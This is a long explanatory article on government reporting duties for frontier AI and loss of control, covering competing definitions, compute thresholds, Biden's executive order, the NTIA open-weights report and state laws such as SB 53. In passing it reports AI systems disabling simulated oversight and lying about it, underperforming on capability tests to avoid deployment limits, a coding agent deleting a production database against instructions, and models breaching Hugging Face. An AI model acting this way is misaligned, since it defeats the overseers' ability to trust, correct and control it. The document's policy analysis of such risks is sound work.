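# Government reporting requirements for AI systems that may be hard to control

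## What reporting duties are and what counts as loss of control

Reporting requirements for artificial intelligence are legal duties to give a public authority or the public information about AI models and what goes wrong with them. Most of these duties fall on the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. One danger they address is loss of control, in which a model acts outside the control of its developer or user and control is hard or impossible to regain. The European Union and California already impose such duties, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislatures have also begun to order government agencies to report on loss of control.

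The argument for these duties starts from the fact that a developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while governments mostly do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A government that examines only released models will miss these internal systems.

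### Why a model may be hard to control

Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its outputs score well on some objective, and the objective is usually a stand-in for what they want. Sometimes the stand-in is poor. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. Sometimes the model draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The usual word for a model whose goals conflict with its developer's intentions is "misaligned". ("Goal" here means a pattern in what the system does, and implies nothing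 about an inner life.)

Misalignment matters much more when people cannot notice it and step in, and a model can work around its restrictions or hide what it has done. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would limit their deployment. Models now also regularly identify test prompts as tests. This complicates any reporting system, because much of what a developer can report about a model comes from testing it.

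Evidence from outside the laboratory has accumulated quickly. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 public reports of incidents in which AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, exceeded or tried to exceed the limits their operators had set. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models has done more than any other case to change the laws described later. According to Rudaw, a scientific panel advising the United Nations has since warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. Experts disagree about how far such behaviour could go. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour first.

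### Competing definitions

Loss of control has no settled definition. The definitions in use differ on whether control counts as lost only if people cannot regain it, and this difference matters a good deal legally.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for emergency response, adopts this wording because it excludes less severe events. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments through which developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act, uses a broader description. It refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention whether control can be regained. The full passage,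 which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, also lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a research paper, instead defines loss of control using only events that an outsider could check. An agent is out of control if it takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Considering an unauthorised action does not count, and neither does attempting one that the system blocks.

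These definitions can classify the same incident differently. In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. This is loss of control by the test in *The Missing Boundary*. It is also loss of control on a literal reading of the EU Code, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It is not loss of control by the Safety Report's definition, because the user easily regained control. If an access control had stopped the deletion, the event would not meet the *Missing Boundary* definition, but the EU wording would arguably still cover it, because the user would have been no better able to direct the agent.

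Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring order to this in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by separating three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, as does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
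- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues drew the lines from a review of 130 works. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to support an estimate of economic damage. Eight of the 12 were Bounded and four were Strict. None was a Deviation, which is the main reason they give for not counting Deviation as loss of control. For the line between Deviation and Bounded, they borrowed a threshold of $1 billion in economic loss (about $1.4 billion after inflation) from a 2011 US government risk assessment.

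The taxonomy is useful for discussing severity but less useful for deciding when a company must report an event. The degrees are meant to combine how severe an event is with how hard it is to stop, but the taxonomy uses the same dollar estimate for both, so in practice they rank events by cost. Cost becomes clear only late, and a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, may cost nothing. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

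### Why a vague definition makes a poor trigger

A legal trigger is the fact that starts a duty. Someone at a company has to decide, often within days, whether the trigger has been met, and a regulator may later have to prove that it was. A definition that works well enough in a scientific review can therefore work badly as a legal trigger.

If the definition of loss of control is too broad, the authority will be flooded with trivial reports. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the broadest reading includes even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", because officials who read many trivial reports under an alarming name may come to doubt the danger itself. A definition that is too narrow leaves out incidents the authority should hear about. California's original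 law, SB 53, tied its loss-of-control trigger to death or bodily injury, and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI breach. A trigger that applied only once control could not be recovered would be worse still, because the report would arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

A vague definition also lets the developer decide what counts as loss of control. SB 53's catastrophic risks include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as quoted in a California State Assembly analysis. That wording leaves unclear whether an agent evades control when it ignores one instruction or only when it resists shutdown. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of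 control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. Their own test, for models that developers use internally, is whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The test usefully accounts for time, but applying it requires judgement about controls that outsiders rarely see.

The checkable definition in *The Missing Boundary* comes closest to what a statute needs. However, it omits blocked attempts, which an authority interested in near misses would want to hear about, and it depends on the operator having set limits. No event-based trigger will cover every kind of loss of control, because gradual reliance on AI systems produces no incident to report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priotities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control to AI systems as well as those in which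 systems actively undermine it.

### Five kinds of duty

Incident reports are one of several instruments that governments use. The five below differ in what they reveal and how early.

| Duty | What it reveals | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a training run | That a large model is coming, and who is training it | Before or during training |
| Published safety framework | The procedures a developer promises to follow | Before any particular model, with later updates |
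| Risk report | What the developer thinks its models could do and how well its safeguards work | At release, or at intervals for models in internal use |
| Incident report | That a specified event has happened | Hours to weeks after the developer discovers it |
| Agency report to a legislature | What the government itself knows or has concluded | On a date the legislature sets |

Advance notice gives an authority time but almost no information about the model's behaviour, because the model is unfinished or does not exist yet. When the EU's duties began on 2 August 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a two-week deadline for giving notice of the largest models, including those that companies were only planning to train. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues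 (2025) proposed that notice be due when a developer commits resources to the main training run.

A safety framework is a set of promises, so its value depends on what the developer chose to promise. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the bill prescribed no particular standards and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that set itself easy rules and kept them would satisfy such a law, though outsiders could at least hold it to those rules.

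Of the five, the risk report is the most likely to expose a problem in an unreleased model before any harm occurs, because a developer must write it even if nothing has gone wrong. California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. But the information is the developer's own assessment and is subject to the testing difficulties described above. Carlucci and colleagues searched the public record for who inside a frontier company carries out these assessments and files the summaries. They found nobody named, so although such people may well exist, outsiders cannot confirm it.

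An incident report describes something that has already happened, which makes it harder to dismiss than a forecast, but also means it comes after the event. California generally gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. These periods start when the developer discovers or learns of the incident, so a model that conceals its actions also delays the report. Bouke found that incident reports and safety tests describe similar events in terms that are hard to compare.

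In an agency report, one part of government reports to another. For instance, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. An agency can report only what it knows, so this kind of duty depends on the other four kinds or on what companies volunteer.

### Compute thresholds

Most lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to define which models these duties cover. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and it tracks cost, so a threshold keeps small firms out. It also correlates with capability, though imperfectly. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which places heavier duties on its developer. California's threshold is 10^26.

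For most language models a short formula gives the figure:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. Erben and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

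Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU threshold and 10% below California's. The developer would have to give the EU notice and a risk assessment, but this model alone would not bring the developer under California's law.

The European Commission (2025) also accepts an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. The same training run would take about 104 days on 25,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40% of that speed. The two methods should roughly agree, so a regulator can use one to check the other.

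Errors in estimating compute matter most near a threshold. The European Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so an estimate of 9 × 10^25 has a range of 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, which includes the California threshold. Design choices matter even more. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some parameters are active for any given token, and only those count. If our 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Developers may also leave out the compute that trained a larger "parent" model when they train a smaller one to imitate it. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. They recommend using regularly revised thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to measure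 danger.

### Monitoring and restriction

All five duties are forms of monitoring because they require someone to hand over information. Restrictions instead limit what a developer may do. Examples include requiring a licence to train a model or official approval to release it, ordering a model to be shut down, and limiting the publication of weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model.

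Under pure monitoring, a developer that files a complete and accurate risk report on time has complied with the law and may release the model the next day, even if the report is alarming. Fines do not change this, because they apply to late or false reports and broken promises, not to the release of a dangerous model that was honestly described.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited some deployments and required audits. SB 53 dropped those provisions but kept disclosure and incident reporting. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes these requirements as inadequate for catastrophic risk. In the EU, developers report to an authority that, since 2 August 2026, can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce risks or recall the model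 from the market.

Monitoring appeals to governments that are unsure of their evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Reports can supply the missing evidence if there is still enough time to act on it. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, that time ends at release, because a recall can remove the model from the developer's servers but cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

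## The United States, 2023 to 2025: compulsory reports and a decision not to restrict open-weight models

For about a year, companies training the largest AI models in the United States had to tell the federal government what they were building and how their safety tests had gone. President Joe Biden created this requirement by executive order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In the same order, Biden asked whether the government should stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. The agency that responded recommended monitoring these models for the time being instead of restricting them. Its recommendation was based on the assumption that the government would have the kind of information the companies' reports supplied.

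### What the order required

The reporting duties in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

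The third example is an early legal description of loss of control. It describes a capability, so a model can meet it before anything has gone wrong. That suits a duty that takes effect before release, but the description is hard to apply because somebody would have to show that a model can deceive its overseers, using tests that a deceptive model might be able to defeat.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The reason, according to Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023), was that companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but further training costing a few hundred dollars can often remove the refusals.

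The order relied on compute thresholds until the Commerce Department defined replacement criteria, so in practice nobody had to judge whether a particular model could evade control. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 12 days at full speed (10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds), or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

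Section 4.2 of the order required developers to report on three subjects:

- Training: what the company was doing or planning, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- Weights: who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- Tests: the results of "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the problems.

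The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Self-replication bears most directly on loss of control, since a model that can copy itself to other machines is harder to shut down.

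The order required companies to report the results of any relevant tests they had run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, but points out that it never required companies to run particular evaluations or to report the emergence of particular capabilities. Section 4.2 also gave the Commerce Department no power to delay, change or stop a model because of what a report contained.

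The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This provision relied on a separate emergency-powers statute and concerned cyberattacks more than loss of control. It has an advantage over the rest of section 4.2 because the information would come from someone other than the developer.

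### A defence statute as the legal basis

Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to report, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents use this act to ensure American industry can supply what national defence needs. It lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of the country's industrial capacity.

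This choice of statute affected the official purpose of the reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs such industry surveys, proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It wanted to know whether manufacturers of military equipment would have access to advanced models, and whether those models were reliable enough to build into aircraft or cybersecurity software. It also wanted to know whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate the models, or use them to develop weapons.

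Loss of control does not fit neatly into this scheme. BIS asked for test results on self-replication, but in a passage about how foreign adversaries and non-state actors might use a model. It came closest to describing a model that acts against its own developer when it warned that unpredictable products could cause dangerous accidents. BIS could still have asked about such behaviour, because the proposed rule let it ask about any risk of concern to national security. But it described mostly industrial uses for the answers, such as deciding whether to invest in safer systems or whether companies needed better protection against theft.

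### The proposed quarterly rule

The rule would have turned a one-off survey into a routine:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months.
2. BIS would send questions about training, weight security, red-team results and other safety matters.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still unclear.
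4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also said that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less compute than the model threshold. Most early notices would therefore have been about models that did not exist yet.

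The schedule was slow for reporting anything unexpected. Suppose a company had filed its notice on 15 April and found the next day that a model was concealing its actions. Its next notice was due on 15 July, and needed only to identify the training runs and clusters. The behaviour might not have come up until the company answered BIS's questions in mid-August, four months after the discovery. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked BIS to require companies to disclose unforeseen system behaviour within one week of discovering it. That would have added a requirement similar to the incident reporting that California and New York later adopted.

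### What the government received

The government collected some information before the order ended. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS later described this as a pilot. The Commerce Department confirmed in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and computing clusters.

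That short statement seems to be the fullest public account of what companies reported. It does not include findings or the number of companies or models. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. Confidentiality probably made companies more willing to be frank, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether any company reported self-replication or deception, or whether any official acted on such a report.

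The comment period on the quarterly rule closed on 11 October 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148. This removed the instruction to collect reports but left the 1950 statute unchanged, so a later president could give the same instruction while the act remains in force. A president can create a reporting duty this way within months, without a vote in Congress, and can end it within a day by signing another order.

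### The question of open weights

While BIS was designing its rule, another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was preparing a report on open-weight models. NTIA advises the president on communications policy. Biden's order had asked for the report to cover the risks and benefits of open-weight dual-use models and to make recommendations. NTIA requested public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in July.

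NTIA began by describing what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can retrain the model in ways the developer never intended, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw their access. People can run the model on their own computers, which protects their data but hides misuse.

It then asked how much risk this adds, which it called "marginal risk". A risk had to pass three tests to count:

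- It must be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It must come from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The tests have a sensible purpose, because restricting open weights achieves little if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But under the third test, each new release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each add little risk while the total grew large. NTIA saw part of this problem, and wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

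The first test also leaves out much of what people fear about loss of control. A model that deceives its user is dangerous whether its weights are open or closed, so the deception itself is not a marginal risk of openness. The marginal risks are that nobody can switch off every copy of an open model, and that users may remove its safeguards or give it more access than its developer would.

NTIA made this last point in an endnote, where it called evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk. AI agents in 2024 could not reliably carry out complex or open-ended tasks, and NTIA concluded that it could not yet discuss the risk meaningfully. The main text on public safety dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. The report therefore did not really assess the danger described in the order's third example.

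### Insufficient evidence in both directions

NTIA found that it could not apply its tests with much confidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and such studies show little about what the next release will add. NTIA concluded that no current model gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than information already on the internet, and it found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It judged the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

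NTIA compared three policies: restricting the publication of weights, watching developments and preparing to respond, or accepting and even subsidising openness. It chose the second, to be carried out as a cycle of three steps.

NTIA wanted the government to start by collecting evidence, encouraging audits and disclosure and compelling them where it had the authority. It was especially interested in closed models more capable than any open one, because they show what open models will probably be able to do later. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

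In the second step, officials would evaluate the evidence. For each risk, the government would keep a file with indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. One proposed indicator was AI agents' ability to manipulate their external environment, which is about as close as the scheme came to monitoring for loss of control. Officials would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one.

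The third step is to act once an indicator crosses its threshold. Restriction would be justified if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Restrictions could range from allowing public access only through the developer's own servers to banning all distribution. Officials could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead control, for example, the materials needed for a weapon.

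NTIA worked through one example in which AI helps a malicious person inside the US make a weapon. The responses depend on how much expertise the person still needs and how easily they can get the materials. In the table, "weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model, "materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "tuning" means security controls on how customers retrain closed models.

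| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Weights, materials or tuning | Weights, materials or tuning | Weights, materials or tuning | Materials or tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Weights, materials or tuning | Weights, materials or tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
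| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or tuning | Weights, materials or tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

Restricting weights is the only response listed in just two of the table's cases. In both, the people involved have modest training and the law already tightly controls the materials. In most other cases, restriction is one of several options, and the responsible agency could decline to recommend any of them. NTIA offered the table to illustrate how a decision might work, not to propose real thresholds. It made no equivalent table for loss of control, where indicators would be harder to choose because there is no ingredient to regulate and the threat may come from the model itself rather than from a malicious person.

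### Weights that nobody can recall

One objection to waiting is that a government can lift a restriction it imposed too early but cannot recover model weights once they have been released. NTIA accepted that release is irreversible. It cited the French company Mistral AI, which released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove it. NTIA also conceded that, without better monitoring, the government might get strong enough evidence to justify a restriction only after developers had released the dangerous models.

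NTIA replied that restricting open weights would also do harm, including to safety. Academics and non-profits that cannot train large models use open ones to study how models work inside, find vulnerabilities and test defences. Companies use them to detect cyberattacks without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. A ban would therefore have made it harder to gather the evidence that NTIA thought was missing. Investment and talent might also move to countries with looser rules, and if those countries kept releasing weights, Americans would still face the same risks. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech.

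The reply is a good argument against a general ban but a weaker one against delaying the release of the few most capable models. NTIA's own list of options included giving weights to vetted researchers first and widening access in stages, which would have kept much of the research benefit while it was still possible to decide against full release. NTIA held that any restriction on access should require significant evidence of risk, but it did not show that the drawbacks of staged release would be too great.

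The US never restricted open weights in this period. An export rule of 15 January 2025 did cover the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it, two days before some of its requirements were due to take effect.

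### The 2024 judgment in late 2026

NTIA's plan assumed that the government could watch closed models and act before open ones caught up. Whether it could depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up.

Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones still varied in 2024. Among the commenters whom NTIA quoted, the Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought that Meta's Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* later found a large difference between those two models, with GPT-3.5 Turbo averaging 75.7 across four scores and the largest Llama 2 averaging 39.9. It found that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, the month of NTIA's report, and that they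 matched OpenAI's newer GPT-4o that December.

More recent estimates are shorter, though they still depend on the test. The research group Epoch AI uses a combined index of general capability. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some of them private, and found that the gap had been smallest around January 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

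| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that some of the apparent catching up is not real. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. For cyber skills, where the danger is more concrete, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and on its tests that gap has since narrowed.

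Even the longest of these figures is short compared with the time the government takes to make a rule. BIS took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose a rule that would only have required companies to report information. Comments closed three months before the order ended, and BIS had still not finished the rule by then. An agency that began drafting a restriction when a closed model first showed a dangerous capability would probably still be drafting it when an open model gained the same capability. NTIA's third step could work in time only if the legal power and the threshold were already in place.

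The lag figures compare models that are already public, so a government that receives reports on a model still in internal use has more time than those figures suggest. Section 4.2 could have supplied such reports. Revoking the section therefore weakened the plan for open-weight models as well as the oversight of closed ones.

Open-weight models have also become more capable. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a leading Anthropic model from February on an AISI test of 70 tasks that run up to expert level, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the same model refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it received in a separate evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. In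 October, a later version, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

This evidence concerns misuse by people and does not show that open models are escaping anyone's control. But NTIA set loss of control aside because agents lacked the skills to act independently, which is no longer true. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face exactly two years after the report. By NTIA's logic, when a capability appears first at a leading company, open models may have it within months.

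NTIA had suggested that developers of open models might reduce the danger by weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights, though it noted that little was known about how well this works. In principle, this should last longer than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model the missing material. But GLM-5.2's results on AISI's cyber tasks give no sign that Z.ai did this.

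NTIA also foresaw the difficulty of restricting weights in one country alone. The two recent open models that AISI compared with the frontier, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both come from Chinese companies. An American ban on publishing weights could cover US developers and perhaps US websites that host the files, but Chinese companies could still publish their models on sites elsewhere, and people could download them there.

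NTIA may still have been right in July 2024. There was little evidence of danger then, and open models have since brought real benefits. AISI weighs "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" against privacy, lower cost and the freedom to customise. But NTIA advised the government to hold off on restrictions while it monitored the risks, and warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of them. The government never imposed the restrictions, and it is unclear whether it did the monitoring.

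The public record does not show whether any US agency still runs the cycle. NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and the order that commissioned them is no longer in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 expands voluntary oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence or approval. A later section covers what agencies now do under it. Federal testers may well examine individual open models, which would supply part of the first step, but the other steps need thresholds and an agency responsible for acting on them. AISI publishes the kind of lag measurement that NTIA wanted, and US officials can use it, but no US agency appears to have published a threshold for acting on it.

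## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

Since President Trump revoked Biden's order, three states have passed reporting laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of its wording, and their laws take effect a year later. All three laws require disclosure but let developers decide whether to release a model. California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, and the governor's veto of it influenced the later laws.

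### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. Developers would have needed the ability to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The law firm ZwillGen lists other requirements in SB 1047 that the legislature later left out of SB 53: safety procedures before training began, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties set as a percentage of the cost of computing.

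Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

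These objections support different changes to the law. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more models, but if the danger depends on where a model is used, it should cover fewer uses. The second objection also doesn't apply well to loss of control, because a model can evade its developer's oversight inside the company before anyone has used it in a hospital or a bank.

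Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. According to ZwillGen, it draws extensively on a report he commissioned from experts after the veto. Yet it kept the feature he had criticised most, a threshold based on computing power, and added a revenue test that limits most of the duties to fewer companies. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in what it requires of the companies it covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also partly addresses his concern about rules falling behind the technology. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, although only the legislature can adopt them.

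### Which developers SB 53 covers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes. Initial training of the 500-billion-parameter model described earlier took 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If its developer then used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

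A company that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it would normally fall outside the law, even if it had removed every safeguard. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and retraining someone else's model usually takes far less. The original developer must still report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it would often have no way of learning about incidents involving retrained copies, and it is unclear whether a heavily modified copy is still its model.

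The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | | Yes |
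| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | | Yes |

Revenue is a convenient measure of which developers can afford to comply, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would have only the lighter duties, however capable its models were. If it breached those duties, for example by concealing an incident, the attorney general could not seek civil penalties under the law, because they apply only to large developers.

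### When a risk is catastrophic

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
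- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is therefore a catastrophic risk only when it could foreseeably lead to harm on this scale. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up gradually. If copies of a model caused $2 million of damage in each of a thousand unrelated incidents, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold.

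The legislature's other exclusions include information people can already find elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and falls in share prices. If a model set off a stock-market crash, investors' losses alone would not meet the damage test.

### Safety frameworks

Each large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased weights, and the use of outside evaluators. The subject closest to loss of control is the risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or starting to use it extensively inside the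 company.

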